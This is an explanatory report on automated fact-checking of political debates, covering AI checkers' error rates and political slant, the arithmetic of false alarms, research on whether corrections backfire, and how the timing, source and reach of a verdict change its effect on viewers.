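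Newer models don't always stick more closely to their sources than older ones. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public leaderboard from October 2026 that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Summarising is a different task from judging a claim, but a checker has to summarise its evidence for viewers, and an error in that summary would undermine a correct verdict.

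### Political slant

DeVerna and Yan examined the websites that OpenAI's search models cited. They scored each site by who had shared it on Twitter, from −1 for sites shared only by Democrats to +1 for sites shared only by Republicans. The citations clustered around −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score. The citations still leaned left when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. Most of the cited sites had high reliability ratings.

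A score like this describes a site's audience. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could have a left-leaning audience and still publish correct unemployment figures. The slant could affect verdicts if left-leaning outlets investigate Republican claims more thoroughly, or if they frame a disputed statistic in a particular way. DeVerna and Yan didn't test whether the models' errors hurt one party more than the other. The answer may vary by product, since Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots relied on noticeably different sources for the same events.

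A model can also treat parties differently when it has the same kind of evidence about each. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages on where German and Dutch parties stood. The models had to describe each position accurately, neutrally and with suitable confidence. They met 97% of the criteria when the evidence was clear and 80% when it was contradictory. The models scored lower on some parties than on others, and the pattern shifted when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A". The researchers concluded that the models were partly relying on prior associations with the parties.

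An operator can use that method by running the same claims with the speaker's party removed or swapped and counting how many verdicts change. Comparing error rates directly takes more data. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of one party's true claims and 10% of the other's, an evaluator would need about 430 true claims from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them would take about 22 debates at Verum Signal's rate of 48 claims per debate, with four in five of them true and the claims split evenly between the parties. The company covered 25 debates in its whole 2026 season. A local station could therefore use a biased checker for years without hosting enough debates to prove the bias.

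### Why many flags would be wrong

Most claims in ordinary political speech are probably true, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than test scores suggest. Suppose a series of debates contains 100 checkable claims, of which 20 are false, a share suggested by data on Italian politicians. A checker that is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims flags 18 false claims and 8 true ones, so 8 of its 26 flags (31%) are wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, 4 of its 23 flags (17%) are wrong.

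The general formula is

**share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]**

where *b* is the share of claims that are false, *d* is the share of false claims that the checker flags, and *f* is the share of true claims that it flags.

This problem is hard to see in fact-checkers' archives because *b* is so high in them. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains that Full Fact and similar organisations don't check a random sample of claims. A test in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) shows how much this matters. GPT-5.4 scored PolitiFact claims for how misleading they were. At the cut-off the researchers chose, it flagged 91% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, but also 34% of those rated true or mostly true.

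The test set contained almost ten times as many false claims as true ones, so only about 4% of the flags were wrong. If 20 of every 100 claims were false, the same error rates would produce about 18 correct flags and 27 wrong ones, making 60% of the flags wrong. That figure is probably too high for a debate, because the true claims PolitiFact checks tend to sound doubtful and are harder to confirm than a routine statistic. Still, an operator should ask a supplier for the false-alarm rate on ordinary speech and not accept a score from a fact-checking archive instead.

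The formula implies that the more honest a speaker is, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. If only 5 of a candidate's 100 claims are false, the checker that is right 90% of the time raises about 14 flags, and two-thirds of them are wrong. The same would happen if fact-checking made politicians more truthful. If they cut their false claims from 20 to 10 in 100, the share of wrong flags would rise to half, even though the checker was as accurate as before.

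### What a stricter threshold buys

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the system flags a claim, but the system will then miss more false claims. The first two rows of the table show the checkers described above. The other two show the first checker with a stricter threshold, using invented but plausible error rates. The last column is the chance that the checker flags a false claim minus the chance that it flags a true one.

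| Checker | False claims flagged (of 20) | True claims flagged (of 80) | Share of flags wrong | Difference in chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 18 | 8 | 31% | 80 points |
| Right 95% of the time | 19 | 4 | 17% | 90 points |
| 90% checker, strict threshold | 14 | 1.6 | 10% | 68 points |
| 90% checker, very strict threshold | 10 | 0.4 | 4% | 49.5 points |

The strict threshold prevents about six false alarms but lets four more false claims through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the system's purpose. Deterrence depends on the difference in the last column, which the strict threshold reduces from 80 points to 68. The looser version would therefore deter more if viewers trusted both equally, but the strict version would deter more if its better record raised *v*, the share of the audience that sees and accepts a verdict, by more than about 18%. This calculation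 leaves out the harm that wrong flags do to the accused politician and to viewers, who can become worse at judging other news.

Another way to be stricter is to ask more than one model. In Hobbs and Hinson's system, evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it. Compared with its strictest model working alone, the system wrongly rejected 2.7 percentage points fewer supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer unsupported ones. Because true claims are four times as common as false ones in the debate example, the rule would prevent about two false alarms per 100 claims and miss less than half a false claim more. Hobbs and Hinson tested the system on claims with a source document supplied, so it didn't have to find any evidence. Models that search the same web may also share mistakes, which would make adding a second model less useful.

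A system can also abstain too often. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five older models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. Operators can make almost any system look good by reporting accuracy only for the claims that received a verdict, so they should also report the share left unjudged.

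Human review is most useful when editors focus on the claims that the software flags. In a debate with 48 claims, the 90% checker would raise about 12 flags. At two minutes each, one editor could review them in 25 minutes, compared with 96 minutes for all 48 claims. If the editor caught three-quarters of the false alarms and let every correct flag through, the share of wrong flags would fall from 31% to 10%. False claims that the software missed would still go unflagged, and in two minutes an editor can open a source but can rarely settle a disputed statistic.

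## Whether corrections change beliefs, and whether they backfire

A correct verdict achieves little if viewers don't believe it. In the early 2010s, many researchers and journalists feared that a correction could also cause what psychologists call a backfire effect, leaving people more convinced of the false claim than if they had never seen the correction. If this were common among a politician's supporters, showing "false" on the screen would strengthen belief in the claim among the voters the politician needs most, and checking every claim would reward lying.

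### The 2010 experiments

The fear that corrections backfire came largely from experiments that Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported in *When Corrections Fail*. In the autumn of 2005, they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock Associated Press article about a campaign speech by George W. Bush. It quoted a real line in which Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For a randomly chosen group, the article also described a Central Intelligence Agency report that found Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons, and no programme to make them, at the time of the 2003 invasion.

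The students then rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with the claim that Iraq had such weapons but hid or destroyed them just before US forces arrived. Among the 97 students who were not conservatives, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% agreed with it. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% agreed with it.

Nyhan and Reifler thought the conservatives had mentally argued against the correction. Someone who reads an unwelcome fact may think of reasons to reject it, and can end up with more arguments for the belief than they had before. Distrust of the media didn't seem enough to explain the result, because a student who distrusted the article could have ignored the correction and kept the same opinion.

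The groups of conservatives were tiny. The published percentages fit either 9 of 14 corrected conservatives against 6 of 19 uncorrected ones, or 7 of 11 against 7 of 22. Chance alone often produces a gap of about 18 percentage points between groups that small. The main statistical analysis, which used the full five-point scale and all 130 students, gave stronger evidence than these percentages, but the finding still depended on a few dozen people at one university.

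The following spring, 197 students took part in further tests. This time, conservatives who read the correction about Iraqi weapons became more likely to accept that the weapons had not existed. Nyhan and Reifler suggested several possible reasons: the Bush administration had moved away from weapons as its justification for the war, conservatives had become less concerned about Iraq, and the new question was simpler.

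A correction of Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped to raise government revenue did backfire among conservatives. Of those who read only the claim, 36% agreed that the cuts had increased revenue, compared with 67% of those who also read the correction. The correction was less direct than most fact-checks, because it acknowledged "recent increases" in revenue before explaining that the total was still below earlier forecasts.

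Another test used a claim that liberals were more likely to believe: that Bush had banned stem cell research. In fact, he only limited federal funding for it. The correction persuaded centrists and conservatives but made no clear difference to liberals. A further test covered a claim in the film *Fahrenheit 9/11*. Across all five tests, corrections backfired in two, and only among conservatives.

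Many people took the results to mean much more. Nyhan complained in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that readers had come to treat backfire as the normal response to a correction, or as the main reason false beliefs survive. ABC News, for example, had told its audience that people ignore or twist any facts that contradict their beliefs.

### Attempts to find it again

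The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter set out to study backfire and expected to find it. They told Poynter (2016) that they ran experiments at the height of the presidential primaries and chose the most controversial politicians and statements. They also corrected claims that politicians had only hinted at, thinking this would annoy the politicians' supporters most.

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) reported five experiments with more than 10,100 people and corrections on 52 issues. None of the corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. If corrections had no effect, about four of the 156 comparisons (three groups on 52 issues) would be expected to show a statistically significant backfire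 by chance.

Wood and Porter recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. These participants may differ from voters in general. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, used a nationally representative sample for one of their three survey experiments. They gave people evidence that contradicted their opinions, in conditions that theory suggested would provoke a backlash, and found none.

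Nyhan and Reifler also worked with Wood and Porter to test a correction of a statement Donald Trump made about crime. Nyhan reported in 2021 that the correction reduced false beliefs about crime regardless of which presidential candidate people supported.

A backfire effect reported for vaccine corrections has also failed to replicate. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2015 that a correction backfired among people who were very worried about vaccine side effects. Haglin repeated the experiment in 2017 with the same methods and questions and found no sign of backfire, according to *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020).

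By 2021 Nyhan considered backfire effects "extremely rare in practice". He thought false beliefs survive mainly because corrections often don't reach the people who hold them, the effect of corrections fades, and politicians and friendly media keep repeating the false claims. Advice to fact-checkers also changed. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, from Skeptical Science, advises them not to withhold a correction for fear that it will backfire.

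### Threatened identities and familiar claims

Researchers have proposed two ways a correction might backfire. A worldview backfire happens when a correction threatens someone's political or moral outlook and they defend it by arguing back, as Nyhan and Reifler supposed the conservative students had done. A familiarity backfire can happen without any political commitment, because a fact-checker usually has to repeat a claim to correct it, and people are more likely to believe statements that feel familiar (the illusory truth effect). A caption saying that apricot seeds do not cure cancer might therefore strengthen the association between the seeds and a cure.

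If worldview backfire is real, live fact-checking is riskiest among the speaker's supporters, on the issues they care about most. Familiarity backfire could affect anyone, but it should be most likely among people who had never heard the claim before, once they have forgotten the verdict but still remember the claim.

Studies have reported worldview backfire almost entirely in subgroups, which differ from study to study. Swire-Thompson and her colleagues list people with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, among others. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find one in which a correction seems to have backfired, even if it had the same effect on everybody.

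The evidence for familiarity backfire is even weaker. The most cited study tested a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. It was never published, and other researchers failed to replicate it. In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues also describe an analysis that found no significant difference, across ten studies, between corrections that repeated the false claim and those that didn't. In another experiment they cite, labelling a claim false without explanation substantially reduced belief in it.

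A vaccine study published in 2017 reported that corrections backfired. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated the study with better measurements, asking several questions about each belief and testing people before the correction, immediately afterwards and a week later. It also added a group who saw only the myths, labelled as myths, because such a brief correction should be especially likely to backfire. None of the corrections increased false beliefs about vaccines in either test after the correction, according to FORRT's *Misinformation lingers in memory*.

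An operator can therefore quote the claim next to the verdict without much risk of strengthening it.

### How unreliable questions imitate backfire

A survey question is reliable if people give much the same answer when asked it twice, with nothing having changed in between. Many questions about political facts are unreliable, either because the wording is confusing or because people have never formed a firm opinion. Measures that combine several questions are usually more reliable than a single question. Swire-Thompson and her colleagues reviewed the research and found backfire effects in 37% of single-question measures but only 8% of combined ones.

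An invented example shows how an unreliable question can make a correction appear to backfire when it didn't. Suppose everyone's real belief in a claim is 5 out of 10, but each person is equally likely to answer 3, 5 or 7. Half of them then read a correction that lowers their real belief by exactly one point, so their later answers are equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6. The other half, the control group, read nothing, and their later answers are still equally likely to be 3, 5 or 7.

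| First answer | Average later answer, with correction | Average later answer, without correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 |

People who first answered 3 seem to believe the claim more after reading the correction, although the correction made every one of them believe it less. Their first answer happened to be unusually low, so their second was likely to be higher, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. In this example, a third of everyone who read the correction would give a higher answer the second time.

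Comparing the results with the control group exposes the mistake. Among people who first answered 3, answers rose by two points without a correction, so the correction lowered answers by one point relative to the control group. A more reliable question would also prevent the mistake. If answers varied by only half a point in either direction, nobody's answer would rise after the correction.

Regression to the mean can't explain the 2010 results in this way, because Nyhan and Reifler asked each student about the claim only once and compared randomly formed groups. But unreliable answers also make random differences between groups larger, especially when the groups are as small as theirs.

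Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. In two experiments, 388 and 532 participants rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10. Some came from Wood and Porter's experiments. After rating each claim, half the participants read a correction of about 60 words that gave an explanation and cited a reputable source. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

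In the first experiment, belief in the average false claim rose by at least two points among 13% of people who had read the correction, compared with 24% of people who had read none. The 13% is therefore not evidence that the corrections backfired. The second experiment gave very similar results, and such a rise was not significantly more common among people who had read the correction for any claim in either experiment.

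The share of corrected people whose belief in the claim rose still varied widely, from 5% for one claim to 32% for another in the first experiment. The highest shares were mostly for claims on which the control group had given inconsistent answers. The consistency of answers accounted for 37% of the variation between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Beliefs were no more likely to rise when people considered a claim important or had believed it strongly, which is hard to reconcile with worldview backfire. They rose more often for unfamiliar claims, such as one that the British spread Marmite is mostly meat. But people also answered least consistently about unfamiliar claims, so the experiments couldn't properly separate unfamiliarity from inconsistent answering as explanations.

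### Correcting claims that people have never heard

A system that flags every claim will introduce some people to falsehoods they would otherwise have missed. A viewer may have been out of the room when the candidate spoke, or someone may see a screenshot of the caption the next day. If corrections can backfire by making a falsehood more familiar, the effect should appear among these people.

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes experiments in which some people read a fact-check without having seen the false claim first. In the first experiment, these people relied on the claim slightly more a week later than people who had read nothing about it. The researchers repeated the test and added groups who answered immediately. Swire-Thompson and colleagues noted in 2022 that the experiments, taken together, did not show that correcting a new claim generally increases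 belief in it.

Psychologists have since run three more experiments on this question, with 1,156 participants. They wrote short news reports about invented events, such as a football club dropping its star player from an important match. In one version, readers learned only that a failed drug test was not the reason. They had never read that it was, so the correction itself introduced the idea. When questioned immediately afterwards, they were no more likely to blame drugs than readers of a version that didn't mention a drug test.

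In the second experiment, half of the 604 participants answered a week later. The correction still didn't backfire, but by then it had almost no benefit left for people who had read only the correction.

The third experiment used corrections that readers had reason to doubt. A city spokesperson denied that the cost of a new stadium had caused a budget deficit, and the player's agent denied the failed drug test. When people explained the events in their own words, those who had read one of these denials mentioned the denied cause more often than those who had not. One participant reasoned that since officials were denying it, the stadium was probably to blame. But the denials did not have this effect when people answered on rating scales. The written answers may also exaggerate the problem, because people who have never heard of the stadium hardly ever mention it, which leaves the number of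 mentions room to rise but almost none to fall.

These experiments measured beliefs about the corrected claim. Constant flagging could do a different harm by making people suspicious of everything. *From emergence to amplification*, a 2026 review of responses to false health information, found no backfire in the earlier reviews it examined. But it cites research by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation made people more sceptical of all information, true or false. Two other research teams found that such measures can do more harm than good among people who had not seen any misinformation.

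An operator that asks viewers only about flagged claims could miss any harm to their belief in true ones. A survey should also include true claims from the same debate. If belief in false claims falls by ten percentage points and belief in true ones falls by eight, viewers have mostly learned to doubt politicians and have become only slightly better at telling true statements from false ones.

### Why some researchers still expect backfire

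Some psychologists still think backfire is real, as Swire-Thompson and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. One reason not to rule it out is that most studies use students or online survey takers, few of whom have built their identity around a conspiracy theory. The 2022 experiments didn't try to recruit people who had. But the studies that reported backfire mostly used similar samples, so the lack of extreme believers can't explain why later researchers failed to find it.

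Backfire might also depend on the political moment. Nyhan and Reifler's two tests on Iraq, only months apart, gave opposite results among conservatives. In the second test, the correction still failed among conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem, but there were only eight of them. Perhaps a correction backfires only while an issue is most heated and party leaders are defending the claim. Wood and Porter's work during the primaries is good evidence against this, though no experiment can cover every controversy.

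The wording of the correction may matter too. Autry and Duarte found in 2021 that a bare denial of something nobody had suggested, such as "the car was not blue", could make readers more likely to think the car was blue, perhaps because they wondered why anyone would deny it. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they used a wider range of stories. Fact-checkers rarely issue such denials, because they respond to claims somebody has made.

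The strongest remaining argument is that people who think the checker has something to hide may treat its denial as evidence for the claim, as the participant did with the stadium. Viewers who regard a broadcaster as an arm of the other party might react the same way. So far, openly partisan checkers do not seem to cause this reaction. *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports that warnings from such checkers made people less likely to believe false political claims and did not backfire. The warnings worked even better on claims that suited the reader's own politics.

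Corrections could still backfire for a small minority of people, even in an experiment where average belief in the false claim falls. Researchers would struggle to identify those people with unreliable questions. But a fact-checking system's effect on voters depends mainly on the average, and in large experiments corrections have made beliefs more accurate on average among both liberals and conservatives.

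### How far beliefs move

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, show that corrections are moderately effective, according to Nyhan's 2021 review. The effect is smaller for claims about real politics than for invented stories. It may also be smaller than the published figures suggest, because journals are more likely to accept studies that find an effect.

In Nyhan and Reifler's stem cell test, the correction reduced agreement with the false claim by about a third of a point on a five-point scale across all the students, though the estimate was uncertain. A shift that size could move some people from "somewhat agree" to "neither agree nor disagree", but many would still believe the claim.

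Some results look much larger. In the 2022 experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, a typical person who had read corrections three weeks earlier believed the false claims less than about 88% of people who had not yet seen any corrections did. But this compares each person's average belief across 21 claims. Averages vary less between people than answers about a single claim do, so the gap would look smaller for one political claim. The participants also had good reason to pay attention, because they knew they would learn whether each claim was true and had to say how surprised they were by the answer.

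Attention may explain much of why fact-checks affect some people more than others. Coppock (2023) found that the effects of fact-checks varied substantially with personality and style of thinking, while the effects of false claims varied little. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was partly because some people spent longer reading than others. A viewer who glances at a caption during a debate would probably learn less than someone who reads a paragraph in a survey.

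A brief label may only cancel out one extra hearing of the claim. In an experiment by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, described in the 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, a label saying that fact-checkers disputed a fake news headline reduced belief in it by about as much as seeing the headline once before increased it. If this held for political speeches, repeating a claim at ten rallies could easily outweigh a single "false" on a debate screen.

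### How long the effect lasts

In April 2011 Barack Obama released his full birth certificate, which disproved the rumour that he was born outside the United States. Few false claims will ever be disproved by clearer evidence. After the release, more Americans accepted that he was born in the country, but Nyhan noted that by 2012 the share had returned to its earlier level.

People partly forget corrections. In the experiment with a one-week delay, readers who had seen both a false explanation and its correction relied on the explanation less than readers who had seen no correction, by 0.89 standard deviations when they answered immediately and 0.39 when they answered a week later. More than half of the effect disappeared even though the stories were invented, so no politician or news channel was repeating the false version during that week. The readers had also forgotten other things, as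 their average score on a 12-question memory test was 9.6 immediately and 5.5 after a week.

The corrections in the 2022 experiments lasted better, and their effect was still large after three weeks. Those corrections included an explanation and a source, and participants had to respond to each one, whereas the corrections of the invented stories were simple denials. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which feature made the effect last, but an operator has good reason to publish a short explanation with each verdict and not just a label.

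Besides forgetting a correction, a politician's supporters in a real campaign may see it only once but hear the false claim repeated many times by people they trust. In a 2015 poll that Nyhan cites, 42% of Americans and 51% of Republicans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, despite more than a decade of news coverage to the contrary.

### Continued influence

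People who accept a correction may still use the false claim in their reasoning, which psychologists call continued influence. In experiments with invented stories, some readers learned that an absent player had failed a drug test, and then that this was not the reason for his absence. They still relied on the drug test more than readers who had seen only the correction. This happened when they answered immediately, so they had little time to forget the correction.

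Researchers have two main explanations. One is that people want a complete account of an event, so if a correction removes the cause without replacing it, they prefer the false cause to none. The other is that people remember both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind more easily because it is familiar, while remembering the correction takes effort.

Under both explanations, a correction should work better if it gives people something to replace the claim. According to Nyhan's review, corrections that offer a different cause are among those that make beliefs more accurate. If a caption in the invented governor's debate says only "False", the only statement viewers have heard about unemployment is that it doubled. A caption that says the rate rose from 3.0% to 4.5% gives them another figure to remember.

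Continued influence can also be political, when people accept the corrected figure but interpret it to suit their existing views, for example by blaming someone else for it. A governor's opponents might learn that unemployment rose by half rather than doubling, and still consider her record on jobs a disaster. They might be right, since a 50% rise is large. Nyhan found mixed evidence on whether more accurate beliefs change people's opinions about an issue, and their opinions of the politician who made the false claim may be even harder to change.

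On this evidence, corrections usually move factual beliefs part of the way towards the truth among supporters of every party, but the effect fades. An automated system could slow the fading by showing the verdict each time a politician repeats the claim, which newsrooms rarely have the staff to do. That might not be enough, because Nyhan found that the effects of corrections often don't accumulate, and voters will hear the claim in many places where no verdict appears.

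## How timing, source and reach change the effect of a verdict

An operator can choose when to show each verdict, whose name to put on it and how many people to show it to. All three choices affect *v*, the share of the relevant audience that sees a verdict and accepts it. The operator can't, however, stop a politician from repeating a claim where no verdict appears.

### Before, during or after the claim

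*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the effect of a correction depends on when people see it. In the study, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside the headline, and some saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

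Tags shown after the headline worked best. They reduced the number of headlines that people misjudged a week later by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside the headline. Tags shown before the headline increased errors by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues think a late tag works as feedback. People who have just made a judgement remember being told whether it was right, especially if the answer surprises them. Someone who sees "false" first may ignore the headline and never connect the two.

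Most of the advantage of late tags came from the true headlines. On the four-point scale, tags shown after a false headline lowered belief in it by 0.12 points a week later, and tags shown alongside it lowered belief by 0.08. The difference could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that a short wait does no harm to a "false" caption, but not that it makes the caption work better. It also suggests that confirming true claims is worthwhile, as well as flagging false ones.

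In the invented governor's debate, the software needed 13 to 32 seconds, so its caption would arrive after the claim anyway. Delaying the video would bring the caption closer to the claim, but these results give little reason to expect viewers to remember it better. In the experiment, nothing came between a headline and its tag, but a candidate may have moved on to another subject by the time a caption appears. A caption that quotes the claim and appears when the candidate finishes answering might keep the benefit of a late tag without confusing viewers, though the experiment didn't test speech.

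Viewers may also benefit less than the participants did. Brashier and colleagues warn that people who scroll mindlessly form weaker first impressions, so a late tag has less to correct. The same probably applies to someone half-listening to a debate. But half the headlines in the experiment were false. "False" captions would be rarer in most debates, so they would be more surprising and easier to remember.

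An older experiment found that immediate corrections have a drawback among the people most inclined to believe the false claim. Garrett and Weeks (2013), in *The Promise and Peril of Real-Time Corrections to Political Misperceptions*, had 574 Americans read a blog post with false statements about who could see patients' electronic health records. One group saw the false statements in red, with a fact-check at the bottom of the page. Another read the plain post, spent three minutes comparing pictures, and then read the same fact-check. A control group read only the post.

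Everyone then answered seven questions, for a combined accuracy score between 7 and 49. The immediate correction raised the average score by 5.2 points and the delayed one by 3.3. But the immediate correction's effect depended heavily on people's existing views of electronic records. The published regression implies that it raised scores by about 7.6 points among the strongest supporters and only 1.2 among the strongest opponents. The delayed correction raised them by about 3.5 points in both groups.

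Garrett and Weeks found that opponents judged the fact-check less credible when it appeared on the same page as the post. They had expected opponents to argue back when the correction interrupted the false story, but found no sign of this. The evidence for the pattern is fairly weak, because the key result was only just statistically significant and the experiment covered a single issue. But Brashier and colleagues also found that late tags worked better than simultaneous ones on headlines that suited the reader's politics. A short pause before the verdict is probably better than an interruption for reaching the speaker's own supporters.

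Operators can also show a verdict more than once. In two experiments with 6,983 people in total, Chae, Groeling and Song (2026, *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*) found that the effects of fact-checks largely disappeared within two weeks, but that simple "accuracy reminders" made them last significantly longer. A broadcaster could therefore publish a summary of the verdicts the next morning and show it again before the next debate, which would cost almost nothing because the claims have already been checked.

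### Corrections during debates

In 2016, Duke University's Reporters' Lab tried pop-up checks by human fact-checkers on a presidential debate. Adair (2016) reported in *Lessons from our first experiment with pop-up fact-checking* that a pop-up in the lower right of the screen could stay up slightly longer than one elsewhere because it didn't cover anybody's face. Two testers wanted to replay the checks later alongside the video. The trial tested the design and didn't measure whether people believed the checks.

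An experiment by the political scientist Amanda Wintersieck, published in 2017, addressed that question more closely. She showed 321 people an edited debate between Chris Christie and Barbara Buono, the candidates for governor of New Jersey in 2013. Most saw a banner at the bottom of the screen in which Fox, MSNBC or PolitiFact rated a candidate's statements as accurate, inaccurate or a mixture of the two.

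When the banner confirmed a candidate's statements, viewers rated the candidate's performance higher and were more likely to say the candidate had won. When it contradicted them, the candidate did worse on both measures. A "half true" banner had no detectable effect, and neither did the name of the organisation behind the check. But with at least ten versions of the video, only about 32 people saw each one, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects from either. It also measured opinions of the candidates, not whether viewers learned the facts. Still, the results suggest that people notice a banner while watching and that a clear verdict influences them more than an ambiguous one.

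The 2024 presidential debates differed in when viewers got fact-checks. In June, CNN's moderators did not correct Donald Trump or Joe Biden, and the network published its fact-check after the debate. In September, ABC's David Muir and Linsey Davis corrected Trump during his debate with Kamala Harris, on subjects that included abortion, migrants and the 2020 election (Gold, 2024). ABC News' *As Trump and Harris spar, ABC's moderators grapple with conducting a debate* (2024) counted four corrections. No study seems to have measured how the corrections affected viewers' beliefs, and the debates differed in too many other ways for later polls to isolate the effect.

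Trump's supporters objected to ABC's fact-checking. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, one Trump adviser said that the moderators had acted "as agents of the Harris campaign" by checking Trump and not Harris. Others called for ABC to lose its broadcasting licence. CNN's approach had suited Trump but spared the network accusations of bias, according to Axios' *Conservatives cry foul as ABC fact-checks debate* (2024).

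Correcting one candidate more often than the other doesn't prove bias, since that candidate may have said more false things. But moderators who can check only a few claims have to choose which ones, and viewers can't tell how they chose. A system that checked every claim and also published the "true" verdicts would give a broadcaster a better answer to complaints of bias, although it probably wouldn't end them.

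### Whether the checker's politics matter

If people accepted verdicts only from their own side, no single system could work for a whole electorate. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested whether they do, using 705 Americans and two chatbots built on GPT-5.1. One chatbot searched only left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles. The other did the same with right-leaning outlets and principles.

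Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot at least one question about each headline, and then rated their trust again. In the first experiment, 412 people used a left-leaning chatbot for four headlines and a right-leaning one for the other four. In the second, 293 people chose which of the two to use, and 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

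Correct verdicts moved trust in the right direction whether or not people thought the chatbot shared their politics. The chatbot's politics made no difference to how much trust in false headlines fell, and mattered only for true headlines far from the reader's own views, where a politically distant chatbot raised trust less than a moderate one did. This broadly matches Wintersieck's finding about Fox and MSNBC and the earlier experiment in *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, which found that openly partisan checkers could persuade people.

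The two chatbots were less partisan than they sounded, though. Both had instructions to cite a fact-checking source such as Snopes where possible, and both were usually right, so they mostly agreed. The experiment shows that people will accept a sound verdict from a chatbot that leans the other way, but not what they would do if left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots gave opposite verdicts on the same claim.

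A familiar brand may also provoke a stronger reaction than an anonymous chatbot. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok, the chatbot built into X, and by its rival Perplexity. The checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers revealed which chatbot had written a check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. An operator should therefore test a system under the name that viewers will see.

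### What wrong verdicts do

He and colleagues also recorded what happened when the chatbots were wrong or couldn't decide. The table shows the average change in trust on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
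| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in that headline fell at least as much as trust in a false headline fell after a correct verdict. People were somewhat better at resisting the opposite mistake, when the chatbot called a false headline true. The label "unverifiable" usually lowered trust too, so a politician whose true claim gets that label may suffer for it. An operator may do better to show nothing when the evidence is inconclusive.

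The table below combines these figures with the earlier example of 100 debate claims, 20 of them false, and a checker that is right 90% of the time. Suppose that viewers react to captions as people in the first experiment reacted to the chatbots, and that their trust in claims without a caption stays the same. The last column shows how much better viewers become at telling true claims from false ones.

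| What viewers see | Change in trust, average true claim | Change in trust, average false claim | Gain in telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "false" verdicts | −0.10 | −0.70 | 0.61 |
| Only "false" verdicts, after an editor removes three-quarters of the false alarms | −0.02 | −0.70 | 0.68 |
| "True" and "false" verdicts | +0.74 | −0.66 | 1.40 |

Showing the "true" verdicts more than doubles the benefit, a much larger gain than the editor provides. A caption would certainly change trust less than a conversation with a chatbot, and viewers may already trust most of what candidates say, which would leave less room for improvement. But the comparison supports the result on timing: systems that only flag falsehoods miss much of the benefit of fact-checking. Captions for all 100 claims would overwhelm the screen, so most of the "true" verdicts could go to a phone or website instead.

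AI fact-checking did much worse in an earlier experiment. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines. On average, the verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. They reduced belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, and increased belief in false headlines that it was unsure about.

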